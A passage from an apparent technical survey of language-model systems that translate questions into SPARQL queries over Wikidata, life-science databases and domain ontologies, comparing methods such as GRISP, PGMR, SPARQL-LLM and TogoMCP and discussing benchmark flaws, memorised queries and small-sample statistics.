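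GRISP, the system with the *Pulp Fiction* example, skips the open-ended exploration to run faster. A small fine-tuned model first writes the query with plain names in place of identifiers. A program then replaces the names one at a time. Once it has settled on the film, it queries for the properties the film has, including director, producer and screenwriter. The model picks from those or chooses "none of the above", which is always an option. If the program had started with pulp fiction as a kind of writing instead of the film, no property would have fitted "director", so the model would have chosen "none of the above" and the program would have gone back to try the film.

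On QALD-10, GRISP was faster than GRASP with GPT-4.1 (6.4 seconds per question versus 22), but its F1 was lower (44.5 versus 72.7). On WikiWebQuestions, GRISP had the higher F1, 78.8 to 75.3. That benchmark comes with about 2,400 training questions, and fine-tuning helps when there are enough examples that resemble the test.

### 335,000 questions from Wikidata's query logs

Walter and Bast built the Wikidata Query Logs dataset to supply those examples. They started from about 3.5 million queries that people had sent to Wikidata's public endpoint between June 2017 and March 2018. The published logs leave out comments, original variable names and longer pieces of text, so many of the queries return nothing as they stand. An agent based on GRASP works out what each query was probably for, repairs it, runs it, and writes one to three questions that the repaired query answers. So far this has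 produced 335,450 question-query pairs, 11 times as many as the largest earlier collection, LC-QuAD 2.0, whose queries all come from templates.

To see whether the new data helps, Walter and Bast trained GRISP once on the earlier datasets and once on about 83,000 pairs from the first release of the new one. These are the F1 scores:

| Benchmark | Trained on earlier datasets | Trained on query logs |
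|---|---|---|
| SPINACH | 4.1 | 29.4 |
| QAWiki | 32.6 | 47.3 |
| QALD-10 | 32.4 | 49.9 |
| QALD-7 | 61.6 | 70.1 |
| WikiWebQuestions | 78.2 | 54.5 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | 73.3 | 42.6 |
| SimpleQuestions | 90.5 | 41.4 |

The gains are on benchmarks with varied queries. Walter and Bast attribute the losses on the last three to conventions that a model can learn only from each benchmark's own training questions. They had GPT-4.1 mini compare the two models' queries without seeing the reference, and it preferred those from the model trained on the logs on every benchmark, including these three. A language model is not an ideal judge of this. However, training on all the data together brought the scores on the three benchmarks almost back to their old level, which fits the explanation.

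Walter and Bast removed every query with an empty result from the dataset, so a model trained on the rest gets no examples of questions that Wikidata can't answer, which may make false answers more likely.

### Placeholders and a separate lookup

Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval*, also keep the model away from the numbers, but without trial queries. In their method, PGMR, the model writes one query with placeholders and describes each placeholder in words. For the *Pulp Fiction* question, its output would look something like this:

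```
SELECT ?place WHERE {
  entity1     relation1   ?director .
  ?director   relation2   ?place .
}
entity1   = Pulp Fiction: 1994 American film
relation1 = director: person who directed a film
relation2 = place of birth: where a person was born
```

A separate program looks up each description in a "memory", a list of identifiers with their labels and descriptions. If exactly one label matches, the program takes that identifier. Otherwise it takes the identifier with the most similar text, comparing vectors as GPT•LODS does. The description distinguishes the film from the kind of writing.

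Sharma and colleagues tested PGMR on LC-QuAD 2.0, which has about 21,000 training and 6,000 test questions, and on the much smaller QALD-10. They compared it with a model that writes identifiers from memory and with retrieval-augmented generation, which here adds to the prompt a list of identifiers that resemble the question. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and gave 25 examples to GPT-4o.

| | Invented, from memory | Invented, list in prompt | Invented, PGMR | F1, from memory | F1, list in prompt | F1, PGMR |
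|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-QuAD 2.0, Llama | 89.84% | 7.23% | 0% | 19.89 | 81.66 | 88.73 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0, GPT-4o | 81.02% | 4.88% | 0.01% | 17.27 | 58.85 | 62.23 |
| QALD-10, Llama | 89.09% | 8.12% | 0% | 3.93 | 35.46 | 39.41 |
| QALD-10, GPT-4o | 83.76% | 11.42% | 0% | 13.20 | 46.52 | 51.19 |

The first three columns give the share of queries with at least one invented identifier. PGMR's zeros follow from its design, because Sharma and colleagues count an identifier as invented if it is not in the memory, and the lookup can return only identifiers that are. Some of the identifiers counted as invented in the first column may therefore exist in Wikidata but refer to something else.

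The F1 scores are better evidence, and they show a smaller gain. PGMR scores much higher than a model working from memory, but only three to seven points higher than a model given a list in the prompt. It also works well on unfamiliar identifiers. T5-Small, a much smaller model, was tested on a version of LC-QuAD 2.0 where every test query contains an identifier absent from the training questions. Its F1 dropped from 44.8 to 22.7 when writing identifiers from memory, but only from 86.8 to 82.1 with PGMR.

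Eliminating invented identifiers did not ensure that queries used the right ones. On QALD-10, GPT-4o with PGMR produced no invented identifiers, but only 65 percent of its queries had the correct set of items and 46 percent had the correct set of properties. GPT-4o with a list in the prompt produced invented identifiers in 11 percent of its queries, but 75 percent had the correct set of items and 54 percent had the correct set of properties.

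The memory also made the task easier than it would be on all of Wikidata, because it contained only the identifiers that occur in the dataset, about 27,000 for LC-QuAD 2.0. When Sharma and colleagues added irrelevant items to make the list up to nine times as large, the share of queries equivalent to the reference fell by only about 4 percent. But even the largest list held only about 0.2 percent of Wikidata's items, and a larger one would contain many more items that share a name.

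PGMR adds less than 0.002 seconds per identifier to the 0.9 seconds that Llama takes to write a query, but it does not use the query's results to revise it. The SPINACH agent, also using GPT-4o, had an F1 of 69.5 on QALD-10, 18 points higher than PGMR.

### Refusing when nothing is similar enough

PGMR looks up each placeholder in its memory and refuses to write a query if the best match for any of them has a similarity score below a threshold. To test this, Sharma and colleagues removed random items from the memory, which made some questions unanswerable. They then measured how often PGMR refused those questions and how often it still wrote a correct query for the others.

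Raising the threshold led to more correct refusals but fewer correct queries on the answerable questions, because some of the right identifiers also have modest similarity scores. Sharma and colleagues consider a threshold of about 0.85 the best compromise. That value is specific to their data and their way of computing similarity, so anyone using another graph would have to find a new one.

A refusal of this kind means that the program couldn't find an item or a property. If Wikidata has an item for a director but no birthplace, every lookup succeeds and the query returns an empty result rather than a refusal. A wrong item with the same name can also pass the threshold. If the film Pulp Fiction is missing from the memory, the entry for pulp fiction as a kind of writing might still match the label closely enough.

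### Permitting only valid continuations

Constrained decoding acts earlier, while the model is writing. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A program can set the probabilities of unwanted tokens to zero so that the model can only choose from the rest. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes how to do this for identifiers. The program stores the valid identifiers in a prefix tree, where those that begin alike share a branch, and at each step permits only tokens that continue a valid identifier.

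Suppose the tree contains only the film *Pulp Fiction* (Q104123), *The Truman Show* (Q214801) and pulp fiction as a kind of writing (Q351718), and the model writes one digit at a time. After "Q" it may write 1, 2 or 3. If it writes 3, every later digit is fixed, and the query will be about the kind of writing. The result will be a real identifier, but the model chose it by its first digit, which has no meaning. *GRAFT* (2026) presents a system for finding scientific papers that reduces the risk of a wrong choice by keeping the 50 most probable partial identifiers at each step instead of one. This takes more computing, since every step involves all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary.

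A tree of all Wikidata items would exclude very little because so many numbers are in use, so the method is more useful with a short list. *GraphRAFT* (2025) describes a program that finds the items in a question, works out which queries the graph's schema allows around them, and restricts the model to writing one of those. The queries are in Cypher, another graph query language, and always execute. *Ontology-Guided, Hybrid Prompt Learning for Generalization in Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2025) applies the grammar of SPARQL in the same way and favours relations that occur near the items in the question.

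PGMR has practical advantages over constrained decoding. The model writes words in place of identifiers, and it produces the right words much more reliably than the right numbers. PGMR also works with any model, whereas constrained decoding requires control over the token probabilities, which companies often don't give their customers. In addition, a prefix tree forces the model to choose an identifier unless the designers add a "none" option, as GRISP does. But constrained decoding can take the surrounding graph into account as the model writes the query, while PGMR looks up each placeholder separately.

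### Real identifiers that are still wrong

Zhang and Tsuda examined 111 wrong answers by the SPINACH agent on two benchmarks. In 37 percent, the agent used a property on an item of the wrong type. In 33 percent, it used the wrong item, and in 30 percent, it used the right identifiers but built the query incorrectly.

Choosing the property is often the hardest part, even when property names are readable. In *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, Soru and Oyewale (2026) tested nine versions of an agent on DBpedia. The agent got elements such as `COUNT` and `DISTINCT` right about 80 to 85 percent of the time, but the properties only 20 to 31 percent. One question was how many unique authors have written science fiction novels. The reference query uses the property `dbo:literaryGenre` and returns 2,892, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 used `dbp:genre` and got 1,116. Both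 properties exist, and they cover different but overlapping sets of books. The reference number is probably too high, because under the SPARQL standard the query counts an author once for each book.

A low score can reflect a fault in the benchmark. *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* describes a set of 1,000 questions about computer science papers in which 723 reference queries limited the number of rows returned, mostly to ten, without specifying an order. A query that returned the complete answer lost points for every row outside that arbitrary selection. After repairs to the questions and reference queries, the same system's F1 rose from 17.5 to 79.0.

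When Walter and Bast gave GRISP the correct query with names in place of identifiers, its F1 on QALD-10 rose from 46.5 to 94.6. Turning names into identifiers is therefore nearly solved, at least for these questions. The remaining difficulty is deciding what to put in the query, including choosing the right property by name.

Most of these errors do not make a query fail. In *GGC*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write queries for a film graph, and 78 percent of its mistakes were errors of meaning, while 21 percent were errors of syntax. They trained a second model to judge from the question and the query whether the query needed correction. Correcting only the queries it flagged raised accuracy from 90.2 to 98.3 percent. Correcting every query raised it only to 92.3 percent, because a correction can also make a correct query wrong. The second model learned from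 the first model's mistakes on the same kind of question, so it may do less well elsewhere.

GRISP has no such judge and accepts the first query that returns anything. Walter and Bast point out that anyone could see that a list of all British monarchs was wrong if it left out Elizabeth II. They think a large language model could easily make that check, but they don't yet know how to get a model as small as GRISP's to do it.

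## Querying life-science databases, and the problem of memorised queries

Wikidata is a single graph with a single endpoint, whereas biologists keep their data in dozens of specialised databases, each with its own vocabulary. UniProt covers proteins, and Bgee records where in the body genes are active. Many of the questions biologists ask need more than one database. Many publishers converted these databases to RDF long before language models could query them. *An Experience Report of Large Scale Federations* (2012) describes the life sciences as an early adopter of semantic technologies and reports a trial that joined 29 datasets. UniProt alone held more than 168 billion triples in 2024, about eight times as many as Wikidata. Researchers can therefore test a model on large graphs with real ontologies without building their own.

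### One query, several endpoints

Suppose a biologist wants the rat genes that are active in the brain and correspond to human genes associated with cancer. UniProt links genes to diseases, a database called OMA matches genes across species, and Bgee has the data on activity. A federated query, which combines data from several endpoints, can use all three. In an invented vocabulary, it might look like this:

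```
SELECT ?ratGene WHERE {
  ?humanGene  ex:linkedTo  ex:Cancer .
  SERVICE <https://oma.example/sparql> {
    ?humanGene  ex:ratCounterpart  ?ratGene .
  }
  SERVICE <https://bgee.example/sparql> {
    ?ratGene  ex:activeIn  ex:Brain .
  }
}
```

The biologist sends the query to UniProt's endpoint, which matches the first line against its own triples. The `SERVICE` keyword makes the endpoint send the lines in braces to another endpoint and join the results. Whoever writes the query has to know three vocabularies and which identifiers the databases share. If Bgee's identifier for a rat gene differs from OMA's, the query returns no rows.

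In *On the Potential of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Data Exploration*, Sima and Mendes de Farias (2023) asked ChatGPT to write this query for the real databases. The UniProt part needed only a looser match for the disease. For Bgee, ChatGPT gave the correct address but the wrong triples.

### A collection of 1,000 questions and queries

Research groups at the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics had been writing example queries for their users for years, sometimes as plain text on a web page. *A large collection of bioinformatics question-query pairs over federated knowledge graphs* (Bolleman, Emonet and colleagues, 2024) gathers more than 1,000 of them from 11 graphs. Each example is a small RDF file with a question in ordinary language, the matching SPARQL query and the address of the endpoint. The publishers also load the examples into their own endpoints, so a program can search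 for them with SPARQL.

The collection can be used to test things that most benchmarks leave out. Most of the examples reflect questions from real users, and 65 of the queries are federated. In most of the graphs, queries average about six triple patterns, while those in large benchmarks mostly have three or fewer.

The examples are awkward to grade against because people wrote them to teach other people. One question is "What are the species available?", which doesn't specify whether the user wants scientific names, common names or identifiers. The reference query reflects one choice, and a model that makes a different one loses points. Other questions make sense only after the previous one, such as "Same as previous but with POABU7 as a query". The databases also change, so an answer that is right today may be wrong next year. Automatic tests check each query's syntax and, on demand, whether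 it still returns at least one row, but they can't establish that the query answers its question.

### SPARQL-LLM

*SPARQL-LLM* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2025) uses these examples to help a model write new queries. The system runs as a public chat service for the Swiss databases.

Before users ask any questions, a program collects example queries and a schema from each endpoint. The schema is derived from the data and lists which properties occur with each class and what those properties point to. The program converts each example and class description into a vector for later searches.

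Suppose a user then asks for the HGNC symbol, the standard short name of a human gene, for the protein P68871. A language model splits the question into "Find protein" and "HGNC symbol for protein", and suggests that the classes Protein and Gene may be relevant. The program retrieves the 20 most similar examples for each part of the question and the 15 most similar classes for each suggested class. It puts all of this into one prompt, and the model writes a query.

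A checker compares the query's triple patterns with the schema before the query runs. In this example, the model had used `rdfs:label` on an instance of `up:Resource`, a combination the schema doesn't contain. The checker reported the error and suggested properties that the class does have, including `rdfs:comment`, and the model switched to one of them. The model usually produces a query that runs after at most three such rounds. The endpoint then executes the query, and the model explains the result to the user.

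This checker resembles the Ontology-based Query Check, but its rules come from the data instead of the ontology's axioms. An undeclared property should therefore cause no false alarm if the schema is complete. Smeros and colleagues acknowledge that this checker can't guarantee a query's meaning either.

For the biological test, Smeros and colleagues used 224 example queries from UniProt, Bgee and Cellosaurus, a database of cell lines. They divided the examples into three parts and tested the system on each part in turn, with the other two available for the prompt. F1 on UniProt was 0.414. This design assumes that no two examples are alike. If the test includes follow-up questions like the one about POABU7, the correct query may differ from an example in the prompt by a single identifier. They also left out queries with empty results, so the test can't show whether the system reports when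 it finds nothing. They don't report a separate score for federated queries.

SPARQL-LLM also won the 2026 edition of TEXT2SPARQL, a public competition. Its F1 in English was 0.72 on DBpedia and 0.85 on a company's graph, compared with 0.61 and 0.64 for the runner-up, ARUQULA. Part of that lead may be due to the underlying model, since SPARQL-LLM ran on GPT-5.2 and ARUQULA on the much older GPT-4.1 mini.

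In experiments on the 2025 competition questions, Smeros and colleagues found that scores fell most when they removed the example queries, and less when they removed the checker. For 11 DBpedia questions, they judged SPARQL-LLM's query to be better than the competition's reference query. The reference answer to "Which country has the highest population?" was a village in India, listed in the data with 9.2 quintillion inhabitants. SPARQL-LLM restricted its query to countries and got the Commonwealth of Nations, which DBpedia wrongly classes as a country.

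### TogoMCP

The Database Center for Life Science in Japan runs the RDF Portal, which brings together about 60 databases. Its TogoMCP server lets a language model query some of them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. So far it covers 28 databases on eight endpoints. *mcp-proto-okn* (2026) describes a similar server for more than 30 American knowledge graphs, on subjects from biomedicine to criminal justice.

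*TogoMCP* (Kinjo, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) separates finding identifiers from writing queries. To answer a question about compounds that bind to the human protein TP53, the agent first chooses ChEMBL, a database of drugs and their targets. It then uses ChEMBL's search tool to find the protein's identifier, CHEMBL4096. Next, it loads a file that describes the database before writing and running a SPARQL query. In one trial, search tools found 75 proteins that matched a question about cancer drugs, while a SPARQL query that looked for the names found three.

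The description file is usually 400 to 600 lines long. It contains the main classes and their properties, seven tested queries, and common mistakes with corrections. After a program explores the endpoint, a language model drafts the file and an expert reviews it. Adding a database takes two to four hours of expert work. The files can keep a model from inventing properties. In one session the model used `cco:mechanismOfAction`, which does not exist in ChEMBL, but it wrote a correct query when given a revised file.

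TogoMCP's agent copies identifiers from one result into the next query instead of relying on federated queries between endpoints, because Kinjo and colleagues found that these often timed out or failed. Copying identifiers can lose data without warning. One test question is which human chromosome has the most genes associated with cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The agent collects the proteins from UniProt, follows their links to a gene database and counts the genes on each chromosome. If a protein has no link, its gene is left out of the count, and the agent may name the wrong chromosome. Of the 50 questions in the evaluation, 42 involve databases on different endpoints.

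Kinjo and colleagues wrote those questions for 23 databases and excluded any that a model could answer from its training data or the published literature. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each question once with TogoMCP and once without any tools. Claude Opus 4.7 then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on recall, precision, lack of repetition and readability. With TogoMCP, the average total rose from 15.10 to 18.55 out of 20. Recall, which rose from 1.85 to 4.08, is more informative than the total because the model without tools got 9.6 of its 15.1 points for readability and lack of repetition. Three of the researchers graded the answers to 20 of the questions without knowing which had used TogoMCP, and their scores rose more, from 11.28 to 16.40. An answer with TogoMCP took 137 seconds and cost 38 cents on average.

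Access to the data should itself improve a model's answers, so the more informative comparison is between the full system and an agent that had the databases but not the description files. That agent gained 2.96 points over the model without tools, compared with 3.45 for the full system, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). It worked out the structure of most databases by running trial queries. The files helped most with unusually structured databases, such as BacDive, which covers bacteria.

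An outside test also found only a small benefit from TogoMCP's files. Zhang and Tsuda (2026) compared TogoMCP with their own system, AutoSchema, which reads the schema from the live endpoint when a question arrives. On single-database questions with lists as answers, gpt-oss-120B had an F1 of 0.122 with no schema information, 0.134 with TogoMCP's files and 0.199 with AutoSchema. In one case, TogoMCP's agent followed a relation that was not in the endpoint and ran out of attempts. Kinjo and colleagues acknowledge that their files can stop matching the databases.

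Zhang and Tsuda also used short factual questions from BioASQ, a yearly biomedical competition. In three of four comparisons, an agent with no schema information did better than one with TogoMCP's files, though some of the differences were small. These questions don't always require a database, and a model may be able to answer many of them from its training.

### Remembering the query instead of using the graph

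Kinjo and colleagues left out questions that a model can answer from memory, but a model can also remember queries. UniProt's example queries have long been public, and the SIB collection on GitHub pairs each query with a question. A model trained on these pages could write a correct UniProt query while ignoring the schema in its prompt. Its good score would then be weak evidence of how well it would do on a hospital's private graph.

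SPARQL-LLM's results contain a hint of memorisation. On the company's graph, which no model could have known, accuracy rose as the prompt included more of the schema. On DBpedia, the amount of schema made little difference, and Smeros and colleagues infer that the models already partly knew that graph. They point out that the models they tested in 2025 finished training before the competition questions appeared. That argument doesn't cover the biological test, because the SIB groups had been collecting their examples for years.

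*SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* describes an attempt to measure the effect on Wikidata. The researchers gave 11 open models the same questions with three different prompts. For "Who developed Skype?", the prompts were:

- the question alone, with an instruction to write a query for Wikidata
- the same, plus the identifiers that the correct query needs: `wd:Q40984` for Skype and `wdt:P178` for developer
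- the question with made-up identifiers, `kg:6211` for Skype and `kg:1548` for developer, and no mention of Wikidata.

With the third prompt, a program put the real identifiers back before running the query. A model that relies only on the prompt should do about as well with made-up identifiers as with real ones. These are the shares of correct answers for six of the models on QALD-9-plus, a widely used benchmark:

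| Model | Question alone | Real identifiers | Made-up identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large (123B) | 6% | 61% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1% | 56% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 40% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-r1 32B | 1% | 46% | 39% |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 1% | 52% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 24% | 8% |

In the first column, even the best model answered only 6 percent of the questions, so these models had not memorised whole queries in a form they could reproduce. Familiar identifiers may still have triggered recall of queries the models had seen, which would fit the drop from the second column to the third. It would also explain why some queries for the imaginary graph contained real Wikidata identifiers.

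But the made-up identifiers remove more than a memory cue. `kg:6211` and `kg:1548` lack the Q and P that distinguish Wikidata's items from its properties, and the third prompt doesn't tell the model which graph's conventions to follow. The smallest model in the table lost two thirds of its correct answers while Qwen 2.5 72B lost only a ninth, which suggests that some of the drop came from confusion rather than from losing the memory cue.

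The researchers see further evidence in MCWQ, a second Wikidata benchmark that few people have used. With the real identifiers, the best model got only 15 percent right. With made-up ones, no model answered more than two of the 155 questions correctly. The researchers attribute the gap between the benchmarks to memorisation. They ruled out clumsy wording because rewriting 140 of the questions did not noticeably improve the scores. But many MCWQ questions combine more conditions than those in QALD-9-plus, so they may simply be harder.

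Nobody has published the same three-prompt test for UniProt or the other biological databases. Orzechowski and colleagues renamed everything in a copy of a chemical-reaction graph, which removes many of the cues but can't prove that a model has never seen the original. Smeros and colleagues would prefer to test models whose training data are public, such as the Swiss model Apertus, so that researchers could check whether the data included a given query.

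## Putting the ontology in the prompt

A model can't have memorised a private graph, so it needs another way to learn the graph's vocabulary. The simplest method is to paste all or part of the ontology into the prompt as text, above the question. Nothing forces the model to follow that text, and the same was true of the plain-text business rules that Rumiantsau and Fokeev gave to models writing SQL.

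### Fifty-one questions about pizza

The Pizza Ontology is a well-known teaching example for OWL, with 100 classes and about 800 axioms covering toppings, bases and named pizzas. *Beyond Statistical Parroting* (Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 51 questions about it. Each model got the question alone, the question with an instruction to stick to pizza, and the question with the ontology. The researchers wrote the ontology in four syntaxes to see whether the format mattered.

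They scored each answer by its cosine similarity to a reference answer, multiplied by 100, so a score of 60 does not mean that 60 percent of the answers were right. GPT•LODS also uses cosine similarity to compare triples.

| Model | Question alone | With pizza instruction | With ontology, RDF/XML syntax | With ontology, other three syntaxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 39.7 | 40.5 | 34.7 | 12.7 to 29.3 |
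| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.5 | 40.6 | 44.3 | 43.4 to 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.8 | 45.1 | 57.1 | 51.4 to 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2 | 44.9 | 54.2 | 50.1 to 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 45.7 | 45.4 | 60.3 | 50.4 to 57.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.4 | 45.7 | 55.2 | 39.7 to 48.1 |

In RDF/XML, the ontology raised the scores of the four larger models by 9 to 15 points. The smallest model's score fell, probably because it couldn't process so much formal text. The syntax mattered even for a large model, although a reasoner would draw the same conclusions from all four versions of the ontology. Llama 3.3 70B scored 39.7 with the ontology in OWL's functional syntax, lower than its score with no ontology.

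The gains also depended on the type of question. These are the scores of the two largest models without and with the ontology in RDF/XML:

| Type of question | Questions | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about a named pizza | 7 | 54.4 → 78.2 | 58.7 → 82.7 |
| Properties, such as toppings | 9 | 37.6 → 65.1 | 37.2 → 57.3 |
| Subclasses | 14 | 46.9 → 60.4 | 51.3 → 51.8 |
| Disjointness | 11 | 51.5 → 57.9 | 44.7 → 50.6 |
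| Cardinality (limits on how many) | 4 | 46.7 → 46.9 | 33.8 → 55.8 |
| Several conditions combined | 6 | 33.9 → 45.4 | 46.2 → 36.0 |

The largest gains came on questions that a model can answer by looking something up. An example is which pizzas have both onion and pepper toppings. The reference answer is Pollo Ad Astra, Sloppy Giuseppe and Cajun, which a model could hardly guess without the ontology. Results were erratic on questions that require combining axioms, although groups of four and six questions are too small to show much.

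Babaei Giglou and colleagues conclude that the ontology significantly reduces hallucinations, but their scores don't measure hallucination. Copying the ontology's wording can also raise a similarity score. One reference answer is "Peperoni Sausage", spelled as in the ontology, and a model that has read the ontology can reproduce the phrase. The researchers knew that similarity was a weak measure. Two people had answered each question, and their answers agreed on 48 percent of the questions according to a similarity test, but on 76 percent when GPT-4o was the judge.

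### Taking the ontology apart

Running a generated query and comparing its result with a reference result is a better test. Fitch and Kurtz did this in *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (July 2026), using their ontology for an archive of brain scans. A typical property in it has this definition:

```
mro:hasHandedness   rdfs:label     "Handedness" .
mro:hasHandedness   rdfs:comment   "Subject handedness: Right, Left,
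                                    Ambidextrous, or Unknown." .
mro:hasHandedness   rdfs:domain    mro:Subject .
mro:hasHandedness   rdfs:range     xsd:string .
```

The comment lists the values the graph uses, so a model can filter for "Left" instead of guessing "left-handed" or "L". Fitch and Kurtz made eight versions of the ontology, most of which left something out, and had eight Qwen models use each version to write SPARQL queries for 21 questions.

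| Version of the ontology | Correct, of 21 | Accuracy | Prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 21 | 100% | 17,600 |
| Without comments and labels | 17 | 81% | 7,600 |
| Compact list of properties, with datatypes | 15 | 71% | 1,900 |
| Compact list, grouped by class | 14 | 67% | 1,900 |
| Compact list | 13 | 62% | 1,700 |
| Bare triples | 10 | 48% | 4,100 |
| Dictionary with abstract names | 4 | 19% | 5,700 |
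| Graph with abstract names | 1 | 5% | 3,800 |

Each row gives the best result from 96 combinations of model, prompt wording and temperature (a setting that controls randomness). A version of Qwen3.6 27B scored highest in the first six rows, and a 35B model scored highest in the last two. The 27B model that scored 100 percent with the complete ontology must have lost at least 81 points with abstract names, since no model scored above 19 percent with them.

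In Fitch and Kurtz's tests, the best score across all versions of the ontology was 24 percent for the 8B model, 38 percent for the 14B model and 57 percent for the 35B models. A good ontology was evidently not enough for a weak model, which makes it hard to defend their conclusion that readable names and annotations matter more than the choice of model.

### How much 21 questions can show

The usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *N* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). When every answer is right, *p* is 1 and the formula gives zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on this formula are usually far too narrow for small tests, and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. The 95 percent Wilson interval is 85 to 100 percent for 21 correct answers out of 21, and 60 to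 92 percent for 17 out of 21.

Every row uses the same questions, so individual answers can be compared across rows. When the score fell from 21 correct answers to 17, four questions went from right to wrong and none went the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so the effect of comments and labels might be chance. For the eight questions lost in the compact list, the probability is one in 128. The drop with abstract names is larger still and is the study's most secure finding.

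These calculations assume that the questions are a random sample of what researchers might ask, but they aren't. One question rewords another, and two more differ only in whether an equipment name has to match exactly. More importantly, Fitch and Kurtz developed the questions, the ontology and part of the prompt together. When a name led the model to make mistakes, they changed the name. When users said "pseudonym" for a subject's ID, they added that word to the property as an alternative label. The 100 percent score therefore shows that people can tune an ontology until a model passes a given test. The model would probably score lower on new questions. Some of the 19-point drop when comments and labels were removed may also come from undoing earlier fixes.

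### Words that the logic ignores

The parts of the ontology on which the models relied most have no logical force. A reasoner ignores labels and comments, and it treats names as arbitrary symbols. Suppose that someone rewrites the small ontology about Mira and Velmar, replacing `ex:birthplace` with `ex:p1`, `ex:Person` with `ex:c1` and `ex:City` with `ex:c2`:

```
ex:p1   rdfs:domain        ex:c1 .
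ex:p1   rdfs:range         ex:c2 .
ex:c1   owl:disjointWith   ex:c2 .
```

If the graph uses the abstract names too, a reasoner finds the same contradictions as before. But a model asked where Mira was born can't tell that `ex:p1` is the property it needs, and neither could a human expert. The low scores with abstract names therefore show that something has to connect the words of a question to the symbols of the ontology, as readable names do. They don't prove that models ignore axioms.

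The axioms may still help once the model has found the right terms. The model answered 17 questions correctly with the version that kept the axioms but removed comments and labels, and 13 with the compact list, which dropped most of the axioms. But the two versions also differ in layout. A cleaner test would keep every name and remove only the axioms, or give a property a name that conflicts with its domain and see whether the model follows the name or the domain.

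Such conflicts occur in practice. In *Enhancing Manufacturing Knowledge Access with LLMs and Context-aware Prompting*, Monka, Grangel-González and colleagues (2025) worked with a factory ontology at the engineering company Bosch. Its class `Equipment` covers plants, production lines and stations, but factory staff often use "equipment" to mean physical machines. A model that relies on the class name will count the wrong things when a user asks how much equipment is on a line. A reasoner can't make this mistake because it never interprets the word, but that also means it can't determine which class the user meant.

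### Clearer names for an existing graph

Few people can redesign the graph they want to query, so *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (Fitch, September 2026) gives the model a translated vocabulary. The test case is DBLP, a computer science bibliography. In DBLP's own ontology, the property `publishedIn` gives the name of a journal or conference as plain text and `publishedInStream` gives its identifier, but the property names don't explain the difference. A "wrapper" ontology renames the properties `venueName` and `venue` and states a range for each.

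The system makes a single call to a language model. The prompt contains instructions for writing SPARQL, the complete wrapper ontology, a few conventions for the particular graph, and the user's question. The model gets no worked examples and can't explore the graph. If it writes the first line below, a program turns it into the second before running the query, with `conf:pods` standing for a conference on databases:

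```
?pub   dblpx:venue              conf:pods .
?pub   dblp:publishedInStream   conf:pods .
```

Fitch tested Qwen3.6 27B on 1,000 questions with both vocabularies. "Match" is the share of queries whose results contain the whole reference result, with or without extra rows. "Exact" is the share whose results contain the whole reference result and no extra rows.

| Vocabulary in the prompt | Match | Exact | F1 |
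|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP's own | 74.9% | 56.0% | 62.3 |
| Wrapper | 89.9% | 81.3% | 79.0 |

With 1,000 questions, chance can't explain a gap of 25 points in exact answers. The cause is less clear because, besides renaming things, the wrapper adds domains, ranges and comments that DBLP's ontology lacks, and a single wrapper term can stand for several triples in the graph. When a term does that, the person who wrote the wrapper has already worked out part of the query, as with the mapping for `soldByAgent` in the insurance test.

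Fitch had also revised the benchmark before this test. Claude rewrote the questions to make their intent explicit, and 266 of them gained the identifier of the person or thing they mention, which removed the need to choose between authors with the same name. The wrapper also raised Match by 9.9 points on the unrevised benchmark, so the revisions don't account for its whole advantage. But Exact rose only from 10.7 to 11.3 percent there, largely because most of the reference results were arbitrary selections of ten rows.

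The prompt's few conventions in ordinary English proved harder to control. An instruction to match names exactly fixed the queries it was meant for, but the model also began to require exact matches for venue names and accents, which broke other queries. Fitch found that after the easy corrections, each new instruction did about as much harm as good. A sentence in a prompt can affect every query the model writes, whereas an axiom enforced by a program applies only to the terms it mentions.

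### Whole answers or partial credit

Fitch argues for judging such systems by Match and Exact instead of F1, because a user either gets the answer or doesn't. F1 rewards partial results even if the question remains unanswered, and it penalizes correct results that have extra rows. On the unrevised benchmark, the wrapper improved the system, raising Match from 43.0 to 52.9 percent, but arbitrary reference rows lowered F1 from 23.0 to 17.5.

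That example is better evidence against bad reference queries than against partial credit, because all the measures rose together after the repairs. Match also allows wrong extra rows. A query that returns all ten correct rows and 90 wrong ones passes Match with an F1 of only 0.18, while a query that returns eight of the ten correct rows and two wrong ones fails despite an F1 of 0.8.

Exact rejects both results, so it is the better guide for users who can't tell which rows are wrong. It also separates models that score similarly on Match. Gemma 4 31B reached 90.3 percent on Match, slightly ahead of Qwen3.6 27B, but only 75.1 percent on Exact, compared with 81.4 percent for Qwen. Gemma more often returned unwanted rows along with the right ones. F1 is still useful for measuring how far a system is from the right answer, if the reference results are sound.

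### When the ontology is too large

The complete brain-scan ontology took up fewer than 18,000 tokens, which current models can easily accept. An ontology a hundred times as large would need well over a million tokens for every question. Fitch leaves this problem open.

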